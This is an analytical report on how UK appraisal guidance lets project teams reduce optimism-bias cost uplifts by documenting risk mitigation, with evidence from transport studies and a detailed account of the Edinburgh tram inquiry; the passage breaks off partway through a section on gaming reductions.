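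The distinction also changes the meaning of the fall from 38 per cent to 21. Mott MacDonald linked the decline in bias over a project's life to risks that teams had dealt with or that had passed. But a finished project has only one outturn, so its overrun can be smaller when measured from a later date only if the estimate has gone up in the meantime. Take a project first estimated at £100 million that ended up costing £138 million. For the overrun from contract award to be 21 per cent, the estimate at that point must have been about £114 million. The gap shrank from £38 million to £24 million because the team had added £14 million to its estimate. (The two averages may cover slightly different sets of projects, so these amounts are approximate.)

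In the Treasury's hospital example, the basic estimate stays at £100 million while the uplift falls from 51 per cent to 4. The total drops by £47 million, before counting the cost of mitigation. In past projects, however, much of the uplift seems to have turned into ordinary estimated cost as the team discovered what the project involved. The consultants also noted that capital costs may rise as a team defines its project more fully. An appraiser who sees the uplift fall should therefore check whether the basic estimate has risen. If it has not, the team may have removed a real risk, or it may have removed the allowance for costs it has yet to discover.

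### A risk that struck one project in five

The Treasury's newer method, which subtracts the value of each prevented risk from the uplift, raises a separate problem. For the £100 million Spruce project, HM Treasury cuts the uplift from £66 million to £36 million because the team has spent £10 million to prevent a £30 million risk. This subtracts the full cost of one event, if it happens, from an average across past projects.

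Suppose that event struck one past project in five and added £30 million to its cost, so it contributed £6 million to the average. A team that prevents it should remove £6 million from the uplift and keep £60 million. With the £10 million for prevention, the total comes to £170 million, compared with £166 million if the team does nothing. On average, the measure loses £4 million, although the Treasury's arithmetic shows a saving of £20 million. A department might still choose to pay, much as people buy insurance, but the appraisal should show this as an extra cost.

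The Treasury's method has one reasonable defence. The team may have learned that its project is unusually exposed, for example because a survey has found the ground conditions that cause the £30 million loss. If the loss is now certain without prevention, spending £10 million to avoid it is clearly worthwhile. But then the starting uplift for this project should have been £90 million, made up of the £60 million average for everything else and £30 million for the ground. Preventing the loss brings the uplift back down to £60 million.

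| Assumption | Total without the measure | Total with the measure | Effect of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's arithmetic | £166m | £146m | Saves £20m |
| One in five chance, as on past projects | £166m | £170m | Loses £4m |
| Loss certain on this project | £190m | £170m | Saves £20m |

The Treasury's saving is correct if the loss is certain, but its final total is £24 million too low in both cases. An uplift of £36 million would be right only if the £30 million loss had occurred on every past project. For a project with the same exposure as past ones, the measure breaks even when the loss has a one-in-three probability, because the expected loss then equals the £10 million cost of preventing it.

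To correct the calculation, appraisers need to know how often the risk struck past projects, which determines how much to take off the uplift, and how likely it is on this one, which determines whether prevention is worth the money. The older formula handles past frequency better because a share of the average overrun already reflects how often a cause did damage. In this example, the correct share would be £6 million out of £66 million, or about 9 per cent, and the maximum mitigation score would leave the uplift at £60 million. That advantage depends on the accuracy of the shares, which interviewees estimated from memory and consultants then revised.

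## Do projects that document their risk mitigation overrun less?

Cost estimates usually become more accurate as a project develops, which justifies a smaller uplift for every project that reaches a later stage. An earned reduction gives one project a smaller uplift than others at the same stage because its team has documented mitigation. Because those projects are at the same stage, the reduction is justified only if projects with documented mitigation overrun less than similar projects without it.

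Much of the evidence comes from British transport, where the Department for Transport has commissioned several studies of overruns since 2004. None of them compares teams that documented their risk mitigation with teams that did not. In these studies, average overruns shrink between the first business case and the last, though by less than the department once assumed when setting its uplifts.

### Flyvbjerg's rule

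In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, written with the consultancy COWI, Flyvbjerg (2004) advised the department not to lower uplifts merely because risk management seemed to be improving. He wanted reductions only when "warranted by firm empirical evidence", meaning audits of completed projects. Overruns on the kinds of project he had studied had stayed high for 70 years, despite great advances in forecasting techniques. He warned that cutting the uplifts without such evidence would probably bring back the optimism they were meant to remove.

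His own uplifts came from 252 completed projects in Europe and North America: 172 roads, 46 railways, and 34 bridges and tunnels. He could include only projects with usable cost records, and he suspected that managers with bad overruns were less willing to supply those records, so he thought his uplifts were, if anything, too low.

Flyvbjerg allowed a lower uplift in one case. If a team had carried out an advanced risk analysis, with workshops and statistical calculations, and had already put the resulting allowance into its budget, adding the full uplift would count some risks twice. The team had to prove that its budget included the risk, for example by showing a higher cost per mile than on comparable earlier projects.

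Suppose earlier railways had budgets of £20 million a mile but cost £28 million, an overrun of 40 per cent. A new team that budgets £25 million a mile has covered £5 million of the usual £8 million overrun, so its budget needs an uplift of only 12 per cent to reach £28 million.

This test shows whether the estimate has gone up, not whether the mitigation works. A team could pass by budgeting generously without preventing anything, and the smaller uplift would still be correct. But a team that had found a cheap way to remove a serious risk would fail, because its cost per mile would look ordinary. The test can also mislead if a line is expensive for another reason, such as difficult terrain. A railway estimated at £25 million a mile could then still overrun by 40 per cent and cost £35 million a mile, so a reviewer would have to compare it with equally difficult lines.

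Flyvbjerg suggested reducing the uplift after approval in proportion to spending, so a project that had spent 30 per cent of its budget would keep 70 per cent of its uplift. This method is crude, but anyone can check spending against the accounts, whereas a mitigation score requires judgement. He had no comparably good data for the stages before approval, and left planners to adjust the uplifts upward from their own knowledge of the project.

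### Fixed uplifts for each stage

The department's rail guidance avoided self-assessment by fixing an uplift for each stage, from 66 per cent at the start to 6 per cent at detailed design. But there was little evidence that bias would shrink at the pace the schedule assumed. The first and last figures were Mott MacDonald's upper and lower bounds for non-standard civil engineering. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues pointed out in *Optimism Bias Study* (2015) that the figures in between were extrapolations.

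The department had commissioned the researchers to replace those figures with measured ones. They analysed 2,050 projects by Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure. Most were small renewals of existing equipment, with a median final cost of £509,000. The researchers compared each project's final cost with its "anticipated final cost", an estimate that already included an allowance for risk. On average, the final cost was 7 per cent higher.

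To calculate uplifts for the first two stages, the researchers had to remove the allowance that Network Rail's guidelines called for adding to the basic estimate, which was 60 per cent at the first stage and 40 per cent at the second. Final costs exceeded the estimates with the allowance by 3 and 17 per cent respectively, so they exceeded the basic estimates by about 64 per cent at both stages (1.6 × 1.03 and 1.4 × 1.17 both come to roughly 1.64). From the third stage onward, Network Rail's estimates were supposed to include an allowance from a QRA, and the researchers left it in.

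| Stage | Old uplift | Uplift recommended in 2015 | Estimate to which the 2015 uplift applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Output definition | 66% | 64% | Without risk allowance |
| 2. Feasibility | 50% | 64% | Without risk allowance |
| 3. Option selection | 40% | 18% | With QRA allowance |
| 4. Single option development | 18% | 9% | With QRA allowance |
| 5. Detailed design | 6% | 4% | With QRA allowance |

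The drop from 64 to 18 per cent is therefore partly a change in accounting. If the QRA added 30 per cent to the basic estimate, for example, the full allowance at the third stage would be 53 per cent (1.3 × 1.18). The decline from 18 to 4 per cent over the last three stages is better evidence that estimates improve, because those stages share the same starting point. But the researchers mostly compared different projects. Only one of the 2,050 projects had a figure for every stage, and 1,685 had a figure for only one stage.

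The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* explains that optimism bias is calculated without the contingency a team had set aside, so a figure of 20 per cent does not mean that the forecast was 20 per cent too low. The department took the 7 per cent average as a sign that rail forecasts, with their allowances, were reasonably accurate.

De Reyck and colleagues recommended that QRAs eventually replace uplifts at the later stages, because final costs there were close to the estimates. That result is the most favourable finding for the idea that careful risk analysis can replace an uplift. But they had no comparison group of late-stage projects without a QRA, and Network Rail's databases did not separately record each project's allowance, so they had to assume that teams had followed the guidelines on average. An accurate estimate also doesn't show whether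 teams prevented their risks or just budgeted enough to cover them.

### Averages fall, but medians do not

The results for larger projects are less reassuring. In *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020), the consultancy Oxford Global Projects measured overruns against basic estimates that included no risk allowance. The table shows its international results for railways and roads.

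| | Average overrun | Median overrun | Overrun that 80% of projects stayed within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail: strategic outline case | 56% | 19% | 121% |
| Rail: outline business case | 33% | 19% | 77% |
| Rail: full business case | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Road: strategic outline case | 48% | 16% | 108% |
| Road: outline business case | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| Road: full business case | 22% | 16% | 47% |

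The average overrun falls because extreme overruns become rarer, while the median overrun is no lower at the last stage than at the first. This surprised the consultants, who suggested that planners become attached to early figures and adjust them too little, and that construction risks remain until the project is built. Major scope changes affect only a minority of projects, which would explain why only the extreme overruns decline. If that is right, a team that has firmly settled its scope has a better claim to a reduced uplift than one that has made many small improvements.

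However, the figures for the earlier stages may not be separate measurements. For railways, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings, IT and rolling stock, the overrun that 80 per cent of projects stayed within is exactly 61 percentage points higher at the strategic outline case than at the full business case. Projects as different as tunnels and software are unlikely to produce the same gap independently. The consultants seem to have estimated one adjustment for each stage and added it to the full-business-case results for every project type. If so, the constant medians are one finding repeated several times.

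De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021) noticed something similar when they reviewed the work for the department in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*. In the accompanying spreadsheet, one figure for roads was identical at two stages to 13 decimal places, and other values matched across categories. The reviewers asked about some of the formulas but could not rerun the analysis because the data were confidential. They still judged the work rigorous and its recommendations plausible. Three of the four reviewers had also written the 2015 rail study.

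The reviewers went back to their own rail data to check the constant median. The medians were 40 and 60 per cent at the first two stages and about zero at the last three, where the estimates included a QRA. The reviewers concluded that the median probably did fall between the strategic and outline business cases, and suggested further investigation. They also argued that appraisers should use the average anyway, because it shows what a large portfolio of projects will cost.

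Those averages fell much less than the department's old uplifts did. At the full business case, the uplifts were 4 per cent for railways and 3 per cent for roads, while the measured averages were 30 and 22 per cent. De Reyck and colleagues suggested that the gap arose because the department applied its uplifts to estimates that included a QRA where one was available.

For railways at the full business case, the old uplift of 4 per cent agrees with the measured average of 30 per cent only if QRAs had already added 25 per cent to the basic estimate (1.25 × 1.04 = 1.30). At the outline business case, where the old uplift was 18 per cent and the measured average 33, the same calculation gives a QRA allowance of 13 per cent. The allowance for identified risks would therefore have to roughly double as projects matured. That could happen if teams kept discovering new risks, but it does not fit the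 idea that the uplift fell because teams had dealt with their risks.

### Are overruns falling over time?

Mott MacDonald believed in 2002 that newer projects were overrunning less, whereas Flyvbjerg saw no change over 70 years. The 2020 update appears to support Mott MacDonald only on the median rail overrun, which, measured from the decision to build, was 40 per cent in Flyvbjerg's data and 19 per cent in the update. The median for roads rose slightly, from 15 to 16 per cent. The overrun that 80 per cent of projects stayed within also rose, from 57 to 60 per cent for railways and from 32 to 47 per cent for roads.

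These changes are not reliable evidence of a trend, because the update combined an enlarged version of Flyvbjerg's database with other records. The rail sample grew from 46 projects to 355 and covered more of the world, but still ended in 2011. De Reyck and colleagues understood that the consultants had also studied changes over time, and asked them to report whether they had found a trend.

In the 2015 rail study, projects from before 2009 needed significantly different uplifts from later ones, so the researchers left them out. They expected forecasts to have improved after Network Rail introduced a standard database of costs. That would be an improvement in estimating, which can happen without any team preventing a risk.

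Estimates still change a great deal before construction. The Office of Rail and Road regulates Network Rail and monitors National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads. It commissioned its *Review of how National Highways and Network Rail manage large renewal projects* (2026) partly because the costs and schedules of large renewal projects often change during development and design.

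Even a clear trend would not show whether individual teams deserve a lower uplift. If overruns were falling everywhere, the department should lower the uplift for every project. If overruns stayed constant, mitigation might still be working while teams took on harder projects or promoters submitted lower estimates.

### What transport planners may do now

The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (May 2024) sets uplifts based on the 2020 averages. Over the three business cases, the uplift for railways falls from 56 per cent to 33 and then 30 per cent, and the uplift for roads falls from 46 per cent to 23 and then 20 per cent. A newer edition has since replaced this one, according to the department's *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* web page.

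Under the 2024 edition, planners avoid double counting by calculating the cost separately with a QRA and with an uplift on the basic estimate, then reporting one of the two totals in the appraisal. The Department for Transport expects the total with the uplift to be higher in most cases, and expects planners usually to report that one, because a QRA leaves out unknown risks.

Planners can still argue for a lower uplift by citing the quality of their risk assessment and the extent of their mitigation. The department considers the case strongest when a team has used an extensive database of similar schemes, added a separate allowance for risks it cannot quantify, and had independent experts verify its costs. These conditions mostly concern the quality of the estimate. The department names the project control framework of Highways England, then the operator of England's main roads, as a successful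 example, but gives no project results to support this.

The limit on reductions is unclear. The department does not generally expect an uplift below the one for the next stage "without justifiable evidence", which for a road at the first stage would mean 23 per cent. Its example puts the limit at 46 per cent, the full uplift for the first stage. On a £100 million road, the two readings differ by £23 million. The department decides the final uplift in consultation with the promoter, so a team cannot choose the reading it prefers.

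Scotland gave practitioners more freedom. Transport Scotland's *STAG Technical Database Section 13 Risk and Uncertainty* (2014) accepts mitigation measures, firmer cost estimates and independent reviews as grounds for reducing the uplift, if practitioners justify and document the reduction. Officials review and comment on the proposed uplift, but the practitioner is ultimately responsible for setting it. Transport Scotland expects the risk-adjusted estimate to rise, on average, as the uplift falls. Estimates seem to have followed this pattern in Mott MacDonald's sample.

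### The nearest thing to a direct test

A study of Sydney Water, an Australian utility, comes closer to comparing careful teams with ordinary ones. According to Oxford Global Projects' review of forecasting methods, Liu and Napier compared 11 water projects, whose teams had used data from past projects to estimate the risk in each component, with 30 construction projects that had conventional estimates. The final contract cost was on average 3.5 per cent below the amount at contract award in the first group and 5.2 per cent above it in the second. Results also varied less in the first group.

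The gap of 8.7 percentage points is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the budgets at contract award included contingency, so the first group may simply have had larger allowances. A project that costs £100 million is 3.5 per cent under a budget of £103.6 million, and 5.2 per cent over a budget of £95.1 million. The study therefore supports more careful estimating, but does not show whether the teams prevented any problems.

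Two other comparisons in the same review support different conclusions. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that, for 56 construction projects, forecasts based on similar past projects were more accurate than Monte Carlo simulations, which counts against letting a team's own risk analysis replace the uplift. In Saudi Arabia, Allaheim and colleagues built a model that linked overruns to groups of causes, and it predicted costs better than either a flat 10 per cent contingency or a reference class forecast. This partly supports the Treasury's idea of adjusting an uplift by cause, but a cause can help to predict an overrun even if teams have no good way of preventing it.

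Individual projects can show how reducing an uplift goes wrong. Moran and Shreedhar's LSE article describes how officials repeatedly kept HS2's uplifts low, arguing that they had identified the relevant risks, while the estimate for the whole railway rose from £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020. The Edinburgh trams are another example. But well-known failures cannot show how often reductions are justified, because nobody holds an inquiry into a project that reduced its uplift and then met its budget.

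A direct test would need records from many completed projects, showing each project's basic estimate at a given stage, its uplift before and after any reduction, the evidence of mitigation, and the final cost. Suppose hospitals start with an uplift of 51 per cent, and some reduce it to 39 per cent by documenting mitigation. If the reductions are justified, those hospitals should cost on average 39 per cent more than their basic estimates, while the others should cost about 51 per cent more. If both groups overrun by an average of 51 per cent, the documented mitigation has made no difference to overruns.

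The comparison would have to account for how difficult each project was. In the 2015 rail study, projects that Network Rail delivered with a consortium exceeded their anticipated final costs by an average of 12 per cent, while simpler projects were on target. Simpler projects are probably also easier to document, so a researcher who ignored difficulty could attribute their smaller overruns to the documentation.

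The test would also need a large sample. If overruns have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible given the spread of the rail results, a researcher would need about 175 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 12-point difference. The 355 railways in the 2020 update would be just enough if they split evenly between the two groups and someone could add a record of what each team had done about its risks. In 2015, De Reyck and colleagues asked Network Rail to start recording each project's uplift and risk assessment separately, which would supply part of that record for future projects.

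## How did the Edinburgh tram project reduce its uplift, and what followed?

Edinburgh's tram project started with an optimism-bias uplift of 44 per cent in December 2002 and had none four years later. Its managers justified the first reduction by their progress in managing risks, and the last by a plan to make contractors bear the main risks. When the plan failed, nobody restored the uplift. The line opened in 2014, three years late and shorter than promised, at a reported cost of £776 million, compared with the £545 million available.

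The City of Edinburgh Council owned the tram project and had to pay for any overrun. In 2002 it set up a company, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), to deliver the project. The first phase was to run from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven, with £500 million from Scottish ministers and £45 million from the council. Ministers later ordered a public inquiry, the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, under Lord Hardie, who reported in 2023. *Risk and optimism bias*, a chapter of his report, traces the project's allowances through TIE's emails, spreadsheets and witnesses.

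### A tramway classed with three roads

In its draft business case of May 2005, TIE classed the tramway as standard civil engineering, which has an upper-bound uplift of 44 per cent. Mott MacDonald's data included only three projects in that category, all roads. The non-standard category, with 13 projects, has an upper bound of 66 per cent.

TIE explained its choice in *Risk Management*, a marked-up 2005 draft of the risk chapter. It argued that Britain had 20 years' experience of building trams and more than twelve systems in operation, while the non-standard sample included unusual projects such as the Thames Barrier and a jetty for handling explosives. TIE also reported that Mott MacDonald's study team agreed with it. The argument has some force because a tramway is not much like a flood barrier, though it is not much like a bypass either. The Department for Transport's 2004 rail uplifts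 were a closer comparison because they also covered trams, and they stood at 57 per cent for a P80.

Mr Bourke, TIE's risk manager at the time, gave the inquiry another reason. He said that the higher allowance could have made the tramway harder to deliver or worried the bodies paying for it. That is a reason to want a lower uplift, but it has no bearing on whether tram projects overrun like road projects.

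The draft business case also argued that the project could cover the full 44 per cent uplift because the available money exceeded the estimate by 54 per cent. Lord Hardie pointed out that it could not have covered an uplift of 57 or 66 per cent. His point depends on which estimate the uplift applies to. TIE's draft chapter, which covers a single line in 2003 prices, measures the 54 per cent from £243 million, which already included a contingency. Measured from the basic estimate of £219 million, the £375 million grant left a margin of 71 per cent, enough for either uplift. The 57 per cent comparison is still reasonable, because Flyvbjerg (2004) meant his uplifts for the budget at the decision to build, and budgets usually include some contingency. With a 57 per cent uplift on £243 million, the project would have been about £7 million short.

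### From 44 per cent to 24

TIE gave each risk an owner, who judged how far it had been dealt with and chose a mitigation factor. The company averaged these factors within each area of risk and reduced the matching part of the uplift. By February 2005 TIE had cut the uplift to 24 per cent, claiming credit for mitigating about 45 per cent of the original figure. About 10 of the remaining 24 percentage points were a contingency for specified items, leaving 14 for everything else.

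The company attributed the reduction to progress in managing all 237 risks on its register, not to the removal of any particular risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier objected that this described a better system for managing risks, which had not yet been tested in construction. In February 2005, construction was three years away, and TIE was seven months from appointing the engineering firm Parsons Brinckerhoff to design the tramway.

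The consultancy Arup had already warned in its October 2004 review of the business case that averaging the mitigation factors had probably led TIE to underestimate the uplift. An average can mislead if the risks differ in size. If an area contains nine small risks that are fully mitigated and one large risk that is not mitigated at all, the average score is 0.9, even though most of the potential cost remains. Arup asked for more justification, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the later outline business case still did not fully explain why the uplift fell from 44% to 24%.

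TIE also had an outside view. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the planning of one of Edinburgh's tram lines as the first use of reference class forecasting in project management. Bourke had read the 2004 guidance and told the inquiry that it required firm empirical evidence to reduce the uplift, whereas the Treasury's earlier guidance did not. TIE relied on the earlier guidance.

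### From 24 per cent to nothing

In October 2006 Nina Cuckow, a consultant at Turner & Townsend, sent TIE a paper called *Risk and Uncertainty* to help it decide what to report in its final business case. By then the mitigation scores had reduced the uplift to 5.6 per cent. TIE had also begun to report the P90 from its QRA instead of an uplift. Cuckow advised that this substitution was invalid because the uplift was meant for risks outside the register. In her covering email, Cuckow (2006) predicted that the reported figure would be a compromise: "Too high and the project will not be allowed to go ahead".

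The draft final business case, completed that winter, had a QRA allowance of 12 per cent and no uplift. In the approved version of December 2007, the allowance was 15 per cent of construction costs. This came to £49 million, or about 11 per cent of the whole basic estimate of £449 million.

TIE gave two reasons for dropping the uplift. It said that a P90 allowance was more demanding than the usual P80 plus an uplift. It also said that its risk analysis was so thorough, and came so late in the project's development, that it had eliminated optimism. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that an uplift is meant to correct exactly this confidence.

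Cuckow's own figures contradict the second reason. For a basic estimate of £533 million, the P90 allowance alone gave a total of £592 million. Adding the 5.6 per cent uplift to a QRA allowance gave more, £600 million at P50 and £614 million at P80. Flyvbjerg and Budzier repeated the check with TIE's figures from December 2007, which covered the first phase and a planned branch line. The P90 allowance was £51.6 million, while official guidance called for the average QRA result plus a 6 per cent uplift, or £72.6 million. Even a 3 per cent uplift, the lower bound for standard civil engineering, would have given an allowance of about £55.6 million.

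The business case stated that TIE had settled the matter in consultation with Transport Scotland, the Scottish government's transport agency. Lord Hardie found no record of approval. He accepted a former official's evidence that the agency had not endorsed the decision, and concluded that the business case was misleading. Transport Scotland had told TIE that 12 per cent looked optimistic for a rail project. TIE replied that its procurement approach gave the tramway a different risk profile from a traditional rail scheme.

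The estimates suggest that the project was using up its allowance. TIE put the cost of the first phase at £484 million in 2005, including 24 per cent for risk and optimism, and at £500 million in 2006, including 12 per cent. If those percentages applied to the whole estimate, the basic cost rose from about £390 million to £446 million, while the allowance fell from £94 million to £54 million. Some of this shift may have been legitimate, as unknown costs became known. But if the project had removed its risks, it would not have needed to spend the allowance on higher costs.

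### Why the procurement plan failed

TIE had studied earlier British tram schemes and drew up a plan to avoid their problems. Designers would finish their work before builders set a price. A separate contractor would move the pipes and cables under the streets before construction began. TIE would then transfer the design contract to the builders, who would pay for later design changes unless TIE had asked for them. TIE expected optimism bias to be "near 0%" by the time it awarded the contract. In the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*, Lord Hardie called the plan a sensible response to difficulties elsewhere and blamed the project's failure on how the plan was carried out.

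The design was late, mainly because TIE managed the contract badly. Parsons Brinckerhoff stopped work from February to June 2007 because TIE had not given it instructions on critical issues. The council's departments added to the delay by sending many late comments, with each department considering only its own responsibilities.

Moving the pipes and cables also took longer than planned. TIE originally allowed 14 months for this work, then a seven-month gap before construction. When the 2007 Scottish election put the project in doubt, the company delayed the start and changed the plan to 18 months of work with almost no gap. The same work on shorter routes in Manchester and Birmingham had taken about two years. Workers in Edinburgh then found more pipes and underground obstructions than expected.

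TIE thought it had solved the design problem in December 2007, when its chairman met the builders in Wiesbaden, Germany. They provisionally agreed that the builders would take on the risk of design changes for an extra £8 million. The later written agreement left most of that risk with TIE, but its managers did not realise this. One of them, Stewart McGarrity, responded "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE" to a suggestion that the project needed another £25 million for design changes.

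The main contract, signed on 14 May 2008, based its price on listed assumptions, such as that pipes and cables would be moved on schedule. If an assumption proved wrong, the builders could claim more money and time. They could not start the changed work until both sides had agreed a price, so each dispute delayed construction. Both sides knew when they signed that some assumptions were already false. TIE had not estimated in detail what the false assumptions would cost, and Lord Hardie called its actions reckless.

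McGarrity accepted in evidence that the project could do without an uplift only if the builders had taken on the design risk and the pipes and cables had been moved. By May 2008 it was clear that neither condition would be met. TIE could have restored the uplift or asked the council for a new decision, but it had instead spent the spring reducing the remaining allowance.

### Fitting the allowance to the budget

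On 11 February 2008 McGarrity sent TIE's new risk manager, Mr Hamill, a spreadsheet that cut the risk allowance from £49 million to £30.3 million. Other costs had risen by a net £18.65 million, so the total stayed the same. Most of the reduction came from setting procurement risk to zero, three months before TIE signed the contract.

A client can legitimately move money from its allowance to the contract if the builder accepts a risk in return for a higher price. Hamill objected that TIE was reducing the allowance "while the risk has not actually been transferred or closed". McGarrity told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that the changes reflected recent agreements with the builders and that senior colleagues had agreed to them. Lord Hardie found no record of a meeting to approve the changes and could not see how the agreements justified them. He concluded that their real purpose appeared to be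 keeping the price within budget.

By early March TIE had also changed the allowance from P90 to P80, reducing it from about £31 million to £28 million. P80 is a common standard, and Lord Hardie would have had no complaint if TIE had used it from the start. But the council had approved the project on the basis of P90, and he found no written record that anyone had pointed out the change. The change also removed one of TIE's two reasons for having no uplift, because TIE had argued that P90 was cautious enough to replace an uplift.

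Days after the contract was signed, managers told Hamill to cut the allowance for delay by £1.3 million to help pay for last-minute price increases. His model could not produce this result, because changing one risk altered all the others. He typed fixed numbers over the formulas and told his colleagues that he had "pockled" the spreadsheet, a Scots word that implies minor dishonesty. He wrote that this would help "get the final result past CEC [the council] as I doubt they will notice".

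McGarrity pointed out that TIE had also added some risks during this period, including £2 million for road improvements. He regarded the altered sum as immaterial. Lord Hardie agreed that these amounts were small compared with the eventual overrun, and concluded that the allowance would have been far too low even without the 2008 reductions. He considered the episode important because it revealed an attitude, both to the council and to the wisdom of going ahead, that contributed materially to the overrun.

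### What the full uplifts would have forecast

Disputes over the contract had almost halted work by late 2010. After mediation in 2011, the council took over from TIE and shortened the line, which opened from the airport to York Place in the city centre. The council reported a cost of £776 million. Lord Hardie's best estimate was £835.7 million, which also included items such as outstanding claims, compensation to businesses and the cost of borrowing £246.5 million. The council's figure is the fairer test of an uplift for construction costs, because such an uplift is not meant to cover interest.

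The table applies different uplifts to TIE's basic estimates for the whole line to Newhaven. HM Treasury measured its upper bounds from the outline business case, so the table applies them to the 2005 estimate. It applies Flyvbjerg's rail uplifts to the estimate of December 2007, when the council approved the project.

| Stage and basic estimate | Allowance | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2005, about £390m | TIE's 24% | £484m |
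| | 44% (Treasury, standard civil engineering) | £562m |
| | 66% (Treasury, non-standard civil engineering) | £648m |
| 2007, £449m | TIE's QRA allowance, about 11% | £498m |
| | 40% (Flyvbjerg, rail, P50) | £629m |
| | 57% (Flyvbjerg, rail, P80) | £705m |
| | 68% (Flyvbjerg, rail, P90) | £754m |

These forecasts are approximate, because TIE's estimates included expected inflation while the uplifts come from overruns measured in constant prices. Every forecast with an unreduced uplift exceeds the £545 million available, including the one that treats the tramway as a road. All are below the £776 million the council reported for a shorter line.

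Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52 per cent in real terms, apparently measured from the approved £498 million rather than the lower basic estimate. Adding a 57 per cent uplift to the £498 million would have given £782 million, just enough for the shortened line, but would have counted some of the listed risks twice.

A full uplift might not have stopped the project. The business case estimated the benefits of the line to Newhaven at £592 million and its costs at £335 million, in 2002 prices, so costs could have risen by about 77 per cent before they exceeded the benefits. But councillors would have seen that they did not have enough money, and could have planned a shorter line, renegotiated the contract or cancelled. Lord Hardie found that the line they eventually got would have failed a cost-benefit test if anyone had known its price in advance.

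The overrun alone does not prove that TIE's allowance was wrong, since even an accurate P90 is too low one time in ten. The overrun was not an outlier for light rail either. Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined 63 light rail projects and counted only overruns of 143 per cent or more as outliers. The estimates made before construction are stronger evidence against the allowance. TIE's P90 was between 11 and 15 per cent, depending on which costs it is compared with, while a P90 based on past rail projects would have been 68 per cent. The company had also allowed about £11.5 million, later cut to £8.5 million, for risks in moving pipes and cables, and that work overran by about £50 million.

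The Edinburgh case shows that a team can keep a reduction after the reasons for it have disappeared, if nobody has to check. It cannot show how often documented mitigation works, or whether most reductions are mistaken, because Lord Hardie, as he acknowledged, concentrated on what went wrong and not on the risks that TIE handled well.

### A respectable process

TIE's risk management was typical for its time. The company kept a risk register, gave each risk an owner, ran simulations and had outsiders check its work. Flyvbjerg and Budzier judged its methods and planned mitigation similar to those of other projects. Lord Hardie considered that TIE had identified and assessed risks appropriately up to the end of February 2008, but he found that leaving out the uplift went against official guidance.

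Official reviewers were more enthusiastic. Audit Scotland (2007), which audits public bodies, found that the arrangements for managing the project "appear sound", but warned that TIE might miss its cost and time targets unless several key tasks went to plan. In autumn 2007 the Office of Government Commerce, a UK government body, carried out a Gateway review, which the Treasury suggests as a check on mitigation, and a related review of risk. It described TIE's monitoring of risk as "impressive" and endorsed the allowance.

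These reviews were short, and the reviewers depended on what TIE told them. One of TIE's managers kept two slides showing the design falling behind out of Audit Scotland's briefing. The council had planned for Turner & Townsend to examine its risk exposure in more detail, but TIE objected strongly and persuaded senior officials to use the Office of Government Commerce instead. In May 2008 the council's finance director still found the 2007 reviews reassuring, although the reviewers had never seen the final contract.

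The official guidance was partly to blame. Scoring the mitigation of each risk separately was close to what the Treasury asked for, and Lord Hardie accepted that a natural reading of the guidance could lead to inappropriate reductions. But this does not excuse cutting the uplift to zero, because under Scottish guidance at the time, appraisers were supposed to keep an uplift at the lower bound, 6 per cent for non-standard civil engineering, to cover unforeseen risks.

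Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that he would accept a reduction for a team with a documented record of beating the average over time, but that he had never seen such a reduction turn out to be justified. This is one expert's experience rather than a systematic study. TIE would have failed his test anyway, because it was a new company that had never delivered a major project.

### Lord Hardie's recommendations

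Lord Hardie's Edinburgh Tram Inquiry recommended that project managers and funders be cautious about adjusting uplifts and examine critically any claim that mitigation has reduced risk. It did not recommend abolishing reductions. Lord Hardie wanted every version of a business case to allow for optimism bias. He also wanted consultants with experience of similar projects to review the risk assessment at each stage and report to the project's owner, not just to the company managing it, in time to affect the decision to sign the contract. He asked for new uplifts that include a category for light rail and are reviewed at least every five years.

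Scotland's transport secretary, Mairi McAllan, said that the evidence did not support some of the inquiry report's conclusions, according to The Independent's *Edinburgh Trams inquiry report too long and too costly, minister says*. The conclusions about the 2008 reductions, however, rest largely on emails and spreadsheets from the time. The Scottish Government's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report transport secretary statement* lists the subjects of the eleven recommendations addressed expressly to ministers, and guidance on optimism bias is not among them.

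Lord Hardie also made a recommendation about mitigation that has been planned but not carried out. If a business case assumes that the design will be finished or the pipes moved before the main contract, the owner should either delay negotiations until that has happened or approve a new business case, based on the actual state of the work, before anyone signs. Under that rule, the council would have had to reconsider the tramway before May 2008, when the design was incomplete, many pipes had yet to be moved and the budget included no uplift.

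## Are the reductions gamed?

A team games a reduction when it picks scores, categories or methods because of the total they produce. A team that sincerely overrates its precautions is overconfident rather than gaming, though its uplift may be just as low. Managers of Edinburgh's tram project apparently cut its risk allowance to keep the total within budget. Nobody knows how common gaming is, because no public body seems to have compared a large set of mitigation scores with what happened afterwards.

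Honest overconfidence could explain many low uplifts. People deeply involved in a project tend to be more optimistic about it than others, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *A review of optimism bias, planning fallacy, sunk cost bias and groupthink* (2017), written for the Department for Transport. The team suggested that an "illusion of control" might explain this. In one experiment the review describes, researchers told City of London traders that pressing certain keys would affect the price of an artificial stock. The keys did nothing, but the traders' ratings of their own performance showed that they thought they had some control. A manager who gives a score of 0.8 for preventing disputes with contractors may be making the same mistake.

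### Ways to reach a wanted total

Suppose a specialist hospital has an estimated capital cost of £100 million and benefits worth £210 million. Its sponsors want a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.5, the line between low and medium value for money in the HS2 appraisal that Moran and Shreedhar discuss. To reach that ratio, the total cost cannot exceed £140 million. The full 51 per cent uplift raises the cost to £151 million, which gives a ratio of 1.39.

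The table applies two sets of mitigation scores, using HM Treasury's factor shares for non-standard buildings and ignoring the cost of mitigation.

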